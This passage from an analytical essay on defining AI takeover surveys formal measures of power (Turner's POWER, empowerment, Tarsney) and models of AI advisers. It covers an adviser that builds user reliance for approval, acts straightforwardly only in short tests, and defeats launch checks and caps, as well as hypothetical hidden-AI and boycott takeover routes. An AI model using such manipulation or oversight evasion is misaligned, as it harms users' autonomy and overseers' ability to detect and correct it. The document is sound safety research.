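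This definition can be repaired in a similar way, because Chin and colleagues also define being in control of a particular goal. An entity is in control of a goal g if it has some system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. We can then ask whether people are in control of replacing their government, even if they no longer want to replace it. If the answer was once "yes" and is now "no", they have lost control of that goal. The king has lost nothing, because for him the answer was always "no". This version is not trivial, but someone has to choose which goals to ask about.

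Another defence available to Chin and colleagues is the hierarchy of goals. They count giving up at the first failure as a loss of control, along with being radicalised by extreme online content if the new goals no longer serve the person's higher ones. This covers many cases of shrunken or distorted goals, but not changes to the highest goals themselves, because there are no higher goals for the new ones to conflict with.

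Chin and colleagues cite an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran in 2023 on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Chin and colleagues worry that such effects could pull humanity's goals away from what people would actually choose. But looking at the goals people have after the shift can't show us whether they have lost anything. We could instead use the philosopher John Christman's standard, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which depends on whether people formed a desire by reflecting on the options available to them or through pressure, manipulation or ignorance.

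### Losing control when nobody gains it

Chin and colleagues also argue that disruption by AI can be enough to make humans lose control, even if no AI gains it. For example, in a model similar to the two levers, a human tries to turn a light on or off, but a faulty program either passes the signal on or reverses it, and the human cannot tell which it will do.

| | Program passes the signal on | Program reverses the signal |
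|---|---|---|
| **Human chooses "on"** | light on | light off |
| **Human chooses "off"** | light off | light on |

Before the program arrived, the human controlled two sets of worlds, "the light is on" and "the light is off". Now neither of the human's options guarantees either outcome, so the human controls nothing. The program controls nothing either, since the light could be on or off whatever it does. If the human could see what the program was doing before choosing, the human would control both sets again, so the loss of control comes from a failure of sensing.

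In real cases, people can lose abilities without an AI gaining power. AI makes it cheap to produce fake evidence, but courts still have to spend time and money checking it. A court that cannot keep up has lost some of its ability to reach sound verdicts, although no AI is deciding cases. People can also lose skills. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which some participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away without warning, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had one.

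One shared fault could also make many organisations lose control at once. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through APIs in 2025.

Gradual disempowerment differs from these examples because someone usually does gain power, even if nobody seizes it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. In their account, however, the companies that replace workers with AI grow richer and use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes a gradual route in which AI systems acquire economic, cultural and governmental influence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes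 the most extreme case, Anthony Aguirre's idea of "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

A definition that measures only the AI's control gives the faulty light program a score of zero. This is correct about takeover, since the program has not taken over anything, but badly wrong as a sign that people are still in control. Measuring only the AI's control can also mislead in the other direction, because control is not always zero-sum. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made new kinds of medical research possible, and researchers gained control as its abilities grew.

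A loss of human control is not enough to define a takeover either. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people lose control whenever they miss a train, and governments lose it when they lose elections, so "humans have lost control" is true every day. Chin and colleagues accept this and insist that one always has to ask who has lost control and at what level. In a takeover, people would have to lose control at a very high level, and AI systems would have to end up with the power to decide.

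The "who" is hardest to specify for humanity as a whole, which Chin and colleagues describe as lacking a defined centre of authority and explicit objectives. They note that a government could use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense. If a few people could still get everything they wanted from AI systems while everyone else had lost any say, only some human goals would be achievable, and the definition has no rule for combining these outcomes into a single judgement about humanity's control.

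## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

One way to avoid choosing which goals to ask about is to ask about many at once. People who worry about "power-seeking" AI usually think of power this way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines power roughly as "the type of thing" that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing power, infrastructure, skilled labour and social influence all fit this description.

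Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and adds that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". Following Bostrom, Carlsmith lists five things that almost any agent would find useful: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources. This list is a poor guide to takeover because it groups improving one's thinking with acquiring resources. For example, a student who learns statistics gains power in Carlsmith's sense without taking anything from anyone else.

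### An average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this notion exact. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. For a given goal and starting state s, the optimal value V* is the most reward the agent can expect to collect if it plays perfectly. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of the state is then an average over goals:

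POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, since the agent cannot affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In the simplest case, the agent picks one of k outcomes and stays there for good. The discounting then cancels out, and power is the expected value of the best outcome. Suppose each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of the k values is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xᵏ. The expected best is therefore 1 minus the integral of xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

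| Outcomes within reach | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

An agent with no choice scores 0.5, because a random goal gives an average value of 0.5 to whatever happens. The maximum score depends on the size of the world. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent has the greatest possible power if it can move to any state in one step and can stay in any state. In a world with only one state, the powerless bystander from the Cartesian frames meets this condition, so it has the greatest possible power.

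The score also depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be shut down, an agent has the most power when it is off, which brings back the problem of the contented slave. Turner and colleagues deal with this by taking any distribution of goals and looking at every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If one state offers a copy of everything that another offers, and more, then at least as many of the reassigned versions give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

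A similar argument yields their best-known result, that most goals make it best to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a single dead end and the agent could settle in many other states. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to be caught by a ghost on the left does better under most reward functions by going right, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's usual score.

### Learning a skill or taking from others

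An AI's power rises from 0.75 to 0.90 when it can choose among nine outcomes instead of three. It might have learned a skill that opened up six new outcomes, or it might have seized six outcomes that people used to be able to choose. The score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the AI's own options. To tell the two cases apart, we also have to calculate a score for people. Suppose, for simplicity, that people start with nine outcomes and that each side chooses among its own.

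| What happens | AI's power | People's power |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns a skill that opens six outcomes | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.90 |
| AI seizes six outcomes from people | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.75 |
| AI invents something that opens six outcomes for everyone | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.94 |

The main version of the measure assumes that every agent plays perfectly, so learning how to use existing options cannot raise an agent's score. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can give strange results. For example, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket would count as able to win, because one of the tickets they could pick is the winning one.

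They therefore define a variant that uses the best plan the agent knows. In their example, an agent arrives in an unfamiliar environment with five places where it could end up. At first it acts at random, so with evenly distributed values its power is 0.5. Once it learns to reach three of the places, its power is 0.75, and when it can reach all five, its power is 0.83. Its power rises even though the environment stays the same and nobody else loses anything, so this more realistic measure is even worse at separating takeover from growing competence.

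Counting outcomes also brings back the problem of how finely to describe them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where an agent can move around, doing harmless things such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there. With nine states to settle in, an AI confined to Dreamland would have a power of 0.90, the same as an AI with nine ways of running the world economy.

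The obvious objection is that ways of counting sheep are all much alike, so an agent would value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this, but points out that we could then no longer infer much about an agent's preferences from the number of states. We could infer even less about takeover, since someone would first have to decide which options matter.

### Power over other people

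Turner and colleagues measure what the philosopher Seth Lazar calls "power to", which is an ability. An AI that learns chemistry, for example, gains power to make medicines. Their measure leaves out "power over", which is a relation between two parties. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains that one party has power over another, at a minimum, if it can get the other to do things that the other would not otherwise do. An AI has power over a town council if it can cut off the town's electricity until the council obeys.

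Lazar describes three ways of exercising power over people, which are making their lives go better or worse, changing their options, and changing what they believe or want. For example, someone who wants a competitor's trade secrets could hack into an employee's computer or threaten to have the employee's arm broken. They could also show the employee evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society, and Lazar counts this as an exercise of power too.

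Power over people is not enough for a takeover either. Teachers, doctors and newspapers all change what people do by giving them evidence. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude quite clearly exercise power over their users, but in 2024 they had not taken over anything.

Lazar's account is more useful for grading power than for setting a threshold. The degree of power depends on how large and robust its effects are, from choosing someone's advertisements to deciding whether they live. The scope of power is how much of a person's life it covers, and its concentration is how many people are subject to the same power. Small effects can add up across many people, so a system that could sway each voter by a fraction of a per cent could decide an election in an evenly divided country, even though it would have very little power over any one voter.

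A takeover would presumably involve a high degree of power, with a wide scope, over nearly everyone. The AI itself, and not its owners, would also have to hold this power. Lazar's rough test for this is whether the system can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control.

But to apply the definition of "power over", we have to know what people would otherwise have done. This is easy enough for a council under threat, but there may be no clear answer for people who have consulted an AI about every important decision since childhood.

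### Empowerment

Another mathematical measure, called "empowerment", came out of research by Daniel Polani and colleagues on how intelligence might emerge in very simple organisms. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, explain it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes, in other words how much knowing the action tells you about what happens next. The usual definition, which Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, give, looks a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the highest value the agent could reach by varying its actions:

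Empowerment = max I(actions; resulting state)

This formula does not include goals, so nobody has to choose a distribution of them. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The bystander can reach only one state and so scores zero, which is more sensible than 0.5. An agent that can reach three states has 1.58 bits of empowerment, and one that can reach nine has 3.17.

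Empowerment can also measure partial control over unreliable machinery. In the faulty light program example, the human controlled nothing because the program might reverse the signal. If it reverses the signal at random half the time, the human's empowerment is also zero. But if it does so only one time in ten, the human has 0.53 bits, compared with one bit for a switch that works perfectly. A program that always reverses the signal leaves the human with the full bit, because the human can learn to press "off" to turn the light on.

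But it does no better at separating takeover from competence. Going from three reachable states to nine adds 1.58 bits whether the AI learned something or took something. Yiu and colleagues argue that an agent who learns an accurate model of cause and effect necessarily becomes more empowered, and that building a better model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment. For example, an infant who discovers that a stick can move objects becomes more empowered and can later use the stick to reach a toy.

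Hayashi and Takahashi reach a related conclusion about a theoretical learning agent. As the agent gets better at choosing actions, a version of its empowerment rises, and they call the accompanying pursuit of control and open options "power-seeking". By this standard, the infant who picks up the stick to have more options later is also seeking power.

Measuring people's empowerment is more informative. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent that minimises a human's empowerment becomes adversarial, while one that maximises it becomes helpful. They have technical objections to the measure, though. Someone has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and in one of their examples the score never settles as that number grows, because it depends on whether the number is odd or even.

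### Options that cannot be ranked

Turner's measure and empowerment both assign a number to every situation, so they seem to let us rank any two AIs by power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what properties such a ranking must have for agents whose goals are unknown to tend to prefer more power to less.

In Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of "lotteries", meaning probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. An agent has more power in this sense if it survives than if it is destroyed, at least if it could get the same result as a destroyed agent by doing nothing. Free information never makes the range smaller, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. But most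 real choices add some lotteries and remove others, which makes them harder to compare.

Tarsney's counterexample is easiest to follow with four outcomes. An agent chooses between two kinds of influence. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three at a probability of 1/3 each. With a boost, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected value for different agents.

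| Agent's goals | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Average when values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants protection from the one bad outcome, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome, so it prefers the boost. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we cannot say which kind it is more likely to be. Tarsney proves that, as a result, there is no complete ranking of situations that agents with unknown goals always tend to follow. An average like Turner's still produces a complete ranking, but only because someone has chosen the distribution of goals. With evenly spread values, that average ranks the veto and the boost equally.

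The same problem affects the idea that takeover is the top of a scale. One AI could block any law it dislikes, while another could push through a few laws it cares about. Which AI is closer to taking over depends on what is at stake in the laws, so counting lotteries is not enough to rank them.

Tarsney finds an exception in "absolute power", the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could do better than to have it. Absolute power is close to what the total-control definition describes, but having it does not always amount to a takeover. Tarsney gives an example in which several people have it at once. A group of friends are ordering pizza and all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each of them can therefore bring about any order, although nobody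 has taken over the group.

The friends all have absolute power because Tarsney's definition takes everyone else's behaviour as given. A Cartesian frame describes what one agent can ensure whatever the others do, and by that standard none of the friends would control the order. This is one reason to use measures built on guarantees instead. Tarsney also expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and are unwilling to defer, because one person can then get their way only if the others cannot stop them. Gaining power would then to some extent mean taking it from others, but this follows from the conflict, not from the definition of power.

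### What the measure was built to do

Thorstad argues that power in Turner's sense is compatible with benevolent aims. An AI that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would have reason to put itself in a better position to do so, and would count as seeking power. Turner's notion of power also doesn't match any of the forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes.

Thorstad adds that finding power useful is very different from pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help most people achieve many of their goals, but that doesn't mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, since they also care about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AIs will tend to disempower humanity has to show that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad thinks the theorems do not come close to showing this.

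Defenders of the measure can agree with much of this, because Turner and colleagues set out to describe which actions are best for most goals, not to define takeover. They conjecture that agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

The measure ignores where options come from, which makes it unsuitable as a definition but is an advantage when predicting what agents will prefer. An AI that would benefit from six more options has a reason to want them whether it can learn its way to them or has to take them from someone. The prediction is worrying because most possible goals give an AI no reason to prefer learning to taking, so an AI with such a goal will take if taking is easier.

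Another worry is that the prediction is empty. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, points out that if power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, then it is useful because of what the word means. Carlsmith similarly says that power is useful "almost by definition".

Turner and colleagues show that agents do not automatically prefer states with more power. In one small environment, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with a power of 2/3. With evenly distributed values, north-east is the better move two times out of three, because going north is a detour for most goals. Tarsney adds that we can learn something substantial from even the simplest results, namely that agents may accept costs and risks to gain power.

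Carlsmith's argument also separates power-seeking from takeover. One premise is that some AI systems will seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and another is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The measures of power in this section bear mainly on the first premise, and supporting the second requires evidence about what people can still do.

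## An adviser that everyone follows

One contributor to *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* described an AI that gives free advice to anyone who asks and never seizes anything. The advice is so good that most people follow it. People and organisations that listen do much better than the rest and become far more powerful, until the AI "effectively gains control of the world". To speed this up, the AI could advise only those who refuse to deal with organisations that ignore it.

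The hidden AI from the same thread, which always overrules the 75% majority, is nearly the opposite case because nobody chose to listen to it. The adviser's followers know whom they are listening to and seem happy with the results.

The hidden AI looks more like a takeover, because people cannot refuse an influence they don't know about. The adviser is harder to judge, because the story leaves out what would happen if the advice turned bad. The adviser is like a trusted doctor if people would notice and stop listening, but if they would keep following it regardless, it can get them to do whatever it wants.

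Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how people could drift from the first situation into the second. Over a long relationship with an AI, people may lose the habit of checking its answers, even though they are free to ignore any one of them. For example, a driver finds that an assistant's directions are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. Oberman uses the model to challenge "boxing", the idea that an AI is safe if it can only answer questions, because people can ignore the answers.

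### How reliance grows

In each round of the model, the adviser sends a message and the person acts. With probability e, the person does what the message recommends, and otherwise they do what they would have done anyway. So e is the share of behaviour that follows the advice. At e = 0 the adviser has no influence, and at e = 1 it acts through the person. After each round the share changes:

e′ = (1 − d)e + n(1 − e)

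Here e′ is the share in the next round, n is how strongly the message builds reliance, and d is how fast reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high n. The factor 1 − e is there because a message can increase reliance only where behaviour doesn't already follow the advice.

Suppose e = 0.1, n = 0.2 and d = 0.05. Fading leaves 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 of the old reliance, and the message adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so e rises to 0.275 in one round. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, e reaches 0.63 after five rounds and then levels off at n/(n + d) = 0.8. If it switches to messages with n = 0, reliance shrinks by 5% a round.

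In this model, n does not depend on how good the advice is. Oberman chose this to study the worst case, but it means the model only loosely fits an adviser who wins followers by being right. A message can also build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was about to do, and an inspector who looked only for messages that change behaviour would miss such a message.

Estimating e for real people is difficult. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice. But some of them might have done the same thing without it, which the model counts towards 1 − e. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports a study that included a comparison group that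 received no advice. Participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ from those of people who had no adviser, so e was close to zero for that decision.

### What the person can guarantee and what the adviser can change

Oberman measures the two sides' power in different ways. The person's power is what they can guarantee:

W(x, e) = max over plans π, min over messages σ, of V(π, σ)

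Here x is the current state of the world and V is how well things go over time according to a given set of goals. The person chooses a plan, which can depend on what has happened so far but not on what the adviser's messages say. The adviser then sends whatever messages are worst for that plan, and W is the best result the person can guarantee. This is a graded version of what an agent can "ensure" in a Cartesian frame.

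The adviser's power is how far it can move events from the baseline, which is what would have happened without it:

Dev(x, e) = max over messages σ, of the distance between events with σ and events without the adviser

The distance is the largest difference that the adviser can make to the probability of any event, with later rounds counting for less.

In the simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Left alone, they always choose the hard one, but the adviser recommends the easy one. At e = 0.3, the adviser can raise the probability of the easy task from 0 to 0.3, so the person can guarantee only 0.7 per round.

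Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on a distribution over possible goals, since the person already has goals. This excludes Turner's average.
- It must track steering and not luck. Someone who will inherit a fortune whatever they do has good prospects, but this gives them no power over the outcome.
- It must be zero when the messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows every message.
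- It must allow us to subtract what a person can get now from what they could get at the start, leaving one number for the loss. Oberman rejects empowerment on this ground, because a loss in bits doesn't tell us what the person can no longer have.

The requirement about zero prevents one kind of trivial result. The powerless bystander could get the highest score on Turner's measure, but it has no power on Oberman's because nothing would have gone differently without it.

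But the adviser's measure alone cannot define takeover. An adviser that could persuade a whole country to quit smoking would score highly, because Dev counts helpful and harmful changes alike. Oberman accepts this in a measure of threat. To tell a threat from ordinary capable action, we also need to know what people can guarantee.

The main theorem is that relying more on the adviser never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever their goals. It assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do anyway. Without this assumption, more influence can leave the adviser worse off. For example, if an adviser wanted the hard task done but could only recommend the easy one, it would do worse the more it was obeyed.

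Even a little reliance can be harmful, because its effects can accumulate. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the future matters for about ten rounds, and a person who follows the advice one time in twenty could lose up to half of everything they could otherwise get.

Other measures of human power do not assume the worst about the AI. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should try to increase roughly the number of goals that people can freely choose to reach. In the version that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses, a person who can reach with certainty any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person has. The chance of reaching each goal depends on how the AI is expected to behave, so someone with a kind adviser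 who helps with everything has a great deal of power by this measure, even if they could guarantee almost nothing if the adviser turned against them.

### When building reliance pays

Oberman's adviser has no wish to rule anyone. It only wants approval, which it receives each round for the content of its message, plus an extra α × e because people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it costs c in approval now and brings in more later. Whether it is worth sending depends on how much the adviser values the future. It pays only if γ is above

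γ* = c / (αn + c(1 − d))

With α = 1, c = 0.1, n = 0.1 and no fading, the threshold is 0.5. If each message builds a tenth as much reliance (n = 0.01), the threshold rises to 0.91, and only an adviser with a long horizon would try to build reliance.

Suppose γ is 0.95, n is still 0.01, and a memory wipe returns e to zero at the end of each session. A reliance-building message in the first round reduces the adviser's reward by 0.1 and raises e by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the reward in every later round, before discounting. In a fifteen-round session, the discounted gains total 0.097, which is too little to make up for the loss. A sixteenth round brings the total to 0.102, which is enough. An adviser that gives straightforward answers in every fifteen-round test would therefore start building reliance if its operator allowed one more round. With no wipes, it would build reliance for 64 rounds,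 until the person followed it 47% of the time, and then stop because the gains from another message would be smaller than the loss.

Some evidence links potential disempowerment with user approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand, including cases where users seemed to send personal messages that Claude had written, word for word. Users gave higher ratings to interactions with greater potential for disempowerment.

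This finding supports the idea that training for approval can reward reliance, but it also casts doubt on the assumption that the adviser must first give up some approval, c, to build that reliance. If flattery wins approval immediately, the adviser has no loss to recover, so the threshold γ* falls to zero and building reliance benefits the adviser even in a session of two rounds. Short sessions protect people only if manipulative messages win less approval at first than useful ones.

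### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman divides a person's loss into the damage already done to their situation and the guarantee they have lost from here on. Oberman then subtracts a credit if the adviser treats them better than it could. Three common safeguards affect these parts differently.

| Safeguard | Limits the lost guarantee? | Removes the reason to build reliance? | Undoes past damage? |
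|---|---|---|---|
| One check at launch | No | No | No |
| Fixed cap on e | Yes | Not if the cap leaves room to build | No |
| Regular reset of e | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

The check at launch fails because it tests something that later changes. Suppose an inspector certifies that e is low and requires that no message shift behaviour by more than the current e. Every message passes automatically, since a person who follows advice 10% of the time cannot be moved by more than 10%. Meanwhile e rises, which raises the limit.

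A cap prevents this, but small influences can still do permanent damage. If one bad decision can cause permanent ruin and an adviser recommends it every round, then with e capped at 5%, the chance of avoiding ruin for 100 rounds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A reset would not repair the damage. Both safeguards also reduce the adviser's usefulness, because a cap limits good advice as well as bad, and a reset erases useful memory.

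Oberman's results concern one person and one adviser, but a group can lose control of its decisions while each member still mostly controls their own vote. Suppose referendums settle the spending decisions in the hidden-AI story, and every voter follows the AI with probability e. If the AI backs proposal A, which 25% of voters would otherwise choose, A gets e + 0.25(1 − e) of the vote, a majority once e exceeds one third. At a cap of 40%, each voter would still vote as they wished 60% of the time, but the 75% majority would lose every referendum. A regulator therefore cannot set a safe cap by looking at individuals alone. The regulators may also be taking advice from the same AI, and then the cap would not be independent of it. Oberman acknowledges this problem and leaves it open.

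### Freedom from another's will

Oberman draws on republican political philosophy to justify measuring people's power by the worst that an adviser could do, which may seem paranoid if its advice has always been excellent. This tradition traces its idea of freedom to ancient Rome. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Pettit (2024) equates freedom with not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". Pettit imagines a person who can go through any door they like, but only because a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will leaves them open.

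The minimum over messages in Oberman's formula corresponds to the doorkeeper. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave the person with 1 per round, the same as they would get alone. Their overall loss would be zero, but their guarantee would still be only 1 − e, because they could not resist if the adviser changed.

But Pettit's account draws finer distinctions than the formula. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, quotes an earlier definition of Pettit's, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain of the other's choices. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these.

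Honest advice does none of these things. An adviser with many followers could start lying to them, but it would get away with this only if nobody would catch it or leave. Rival advisers and second opinions could limit that power, even if people kept following good advice as often as before. But in the faster version of the forum scenario, the AI gets its followers to boycott organisations that ignore it. This penalises organisations for ignoring the AI, which is interference even if all its advice is true.

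The hidden AI also dominates people on this account, at least if it works by deceiving them or keeping options off the agenda. According to Pettit, someone who learns only afterwards that they were in another's power was unfree all along. But the dominating party has to know that it has the power. If the hidden AI were a collection of simple components with no such knowledge, it would not dominate anyone, even though every budget would be the same. That is an awkward result for a definition of takeover, since the public would be no better able to get its way.

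Researchers can already measure influence that people barely notice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. On each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In Oberman's terms, we would expect this result if e were 0.72. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when justifying their choices. Deferring carried little risk because both options were reasonable, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the specialists would have accepted a bad one.

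Domination is still too common to define takeover. An employer who could fire staff for their political opinions dominates them in this respect, even if the employer never does it. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving and managing one's own affairs. On Pettit's test, people are secure enough in these if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A takeover would require unchecked power over nearly everyone's choices of this kind, or over the decisions they make together.

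### Where the model is too simple

In the model, Oberman measures a person against a fixed baseline, which is what they could have done without the adviser at the start. But unassisted skills fade with disuse, and neither a cap nor a reset restores them. Updating the baseline to match current skills would make things worse, because a driver who had forgotten every route would then seem to have lost nothing by depending on directions.

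People may also turn less to others for help. In *Tailored to you (2026)*, participants who had spent a week asking a chatbot for advice were more comfortable asking it than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Users of a standard chatbot and of one that remembered them had become less comfortable asking people, but users of one personalised with a survey had not. So "what the person would do without the adviser" can depend on how long they have had one and how its makers designed it.

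A single number for reliance doesn't show which decisions people hand over. An e of 0.5 could describe someone who always takes advice about dinner and never about elections, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates of potential disempowerment in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than overall. The reliance that matters for a takeover is in the decisions that determine who holds power, and those may be a tiny part of daily life.

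The model also keeps people's wants fixed. An adviser that talked the 75% majority into wanting proposal A would win every vote without overriding anyone. Oberman leaves this case for future work, but connects it with the sociologist Steven Lukes's idea that the power to shape what people want leaves them with no grievance to report. Judging the result by people's original wants would detect the change, but it would also count against an adviser who helped someone lose the desire to smoke. Christman's standard would distinguish these cases better, because it depends on how people came to want something.

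For judging the forum's adviser, the model's most serious simplification is that people either obey a message or act as if they had never read it. Real people also use advice to make their own plans. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman shows that people who can do this can guarantee at least as much as the model's people, but it is an open question whether their guarantee also falls steadily as reliance grows.

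More importantly, e stays the same when the advice becomes terrible. In the model, someone who follows 80% of good recommendations also follows 80% of disastrous ones. The model therefore can't distinguish people who follow an adviser because they keep finding it right from people who have stopped checking.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how people respond to wrong advice. The researchers chose difficult questions that the AI would get wrong, and always let participants decline to answer. Participants with access to AI hardly ever declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants sought and followed the advice less, but they still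 declined far less often than people without AI.

Similar experiments could show whether an adviser that everyone follows has taken over. Researchers would have to replace some of its good advice with bad advice on questions that matter, then see how many people followed the bad advice and how soon they stopped. If most people noticed and went elsewhere, the adviser would be influential but would not rule them. If most people kept following it while losing their savings or their votes as a result, it would already have the power to take those from them, even if it never gave bad advice on purpose.

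## AIs that grow rich by lawful means

AIs could also gain influence by earning money, which is not considered a takeover when people do it. Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AIs legal rights, raised this case in a comment on Joe Carlsmith's post *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*. In Barnett's scenario, AIs receive legal rights and join society. Humans survive and thrive, but the AIs gradually and lawfully come to hold the vast majority of wealth, political power and social status. The AIs are sentient and extremely competent, and most of them have strange goals. Most humans regard them as people. They can hold any office and write laws, and they serve no human master. Meanwhile, many humans upload their minds to computers, expand their thinking and stop calling themselves human.

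Barnett asked whether this was an AI takeover and, if so, a bad one. Barnett also asked whether the AIs were aligned, whether the humans had lost power, and whether the outcome was good.

### Carlsmith's answer

Carlsmith replied that an AI takeover is any scenario in which AIs that are not directly descended from human minds end up with most of the power or resources. By this definition, it can be a takeover even if humans keep a little power or find the result pretty great. In Carlsmith's view, a takeover is bad if the AIs' methods strongly violate current human cooperative norms, for example through violence or lawbreaking, or if the future ends up very low in value. Carlsmith suggested calling the first kind an "uncooperative takeover" and the second a "bad-future takeover".

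Barnett's story leaves out two facts needed to tell whether it describes a takeover under these definitions. The first is how much power the uploaded humans hold, since Carlsmith does not count them as AIs. If biological humans had 20% of everything, uploaded humans 35% and AIs 45%, there would be no takeover. If uploads counted as AIs, the AIs would have 80%. The verdict therefore depends on whether the uploads began as humans, even if they have edited their minds until they no longer resemble any human.

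Carlsmith assumed that Barnett meant the other AIs to hold most of the power, so he called the scenario a takeover in which humans lose power. Whether the takeover is bad depends on whether the AIs' alien goals lead to anything worthwhile, which the scenario also leaves out. If they don't, Carlsmith would call the takeover bad and the AIs misaligned, even though they gained power cooperatively and broadly obeyed the law. If the future is high in value, the takeover is not bad and the AIs are aligned.

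Oddly, this means that two groups of AIs could found the same companies, obey the same laws and win the same elections, yet only one group would count as misaligned, because its goals turned out to be worth less. Carlsmith saw a case for reserving the term for AIs that seek power uncooperatively, and said that Barnett's comments were pushing a bit in that direction. People could then say whether the AIs had behaved badly without first judging the worth of alien goals.

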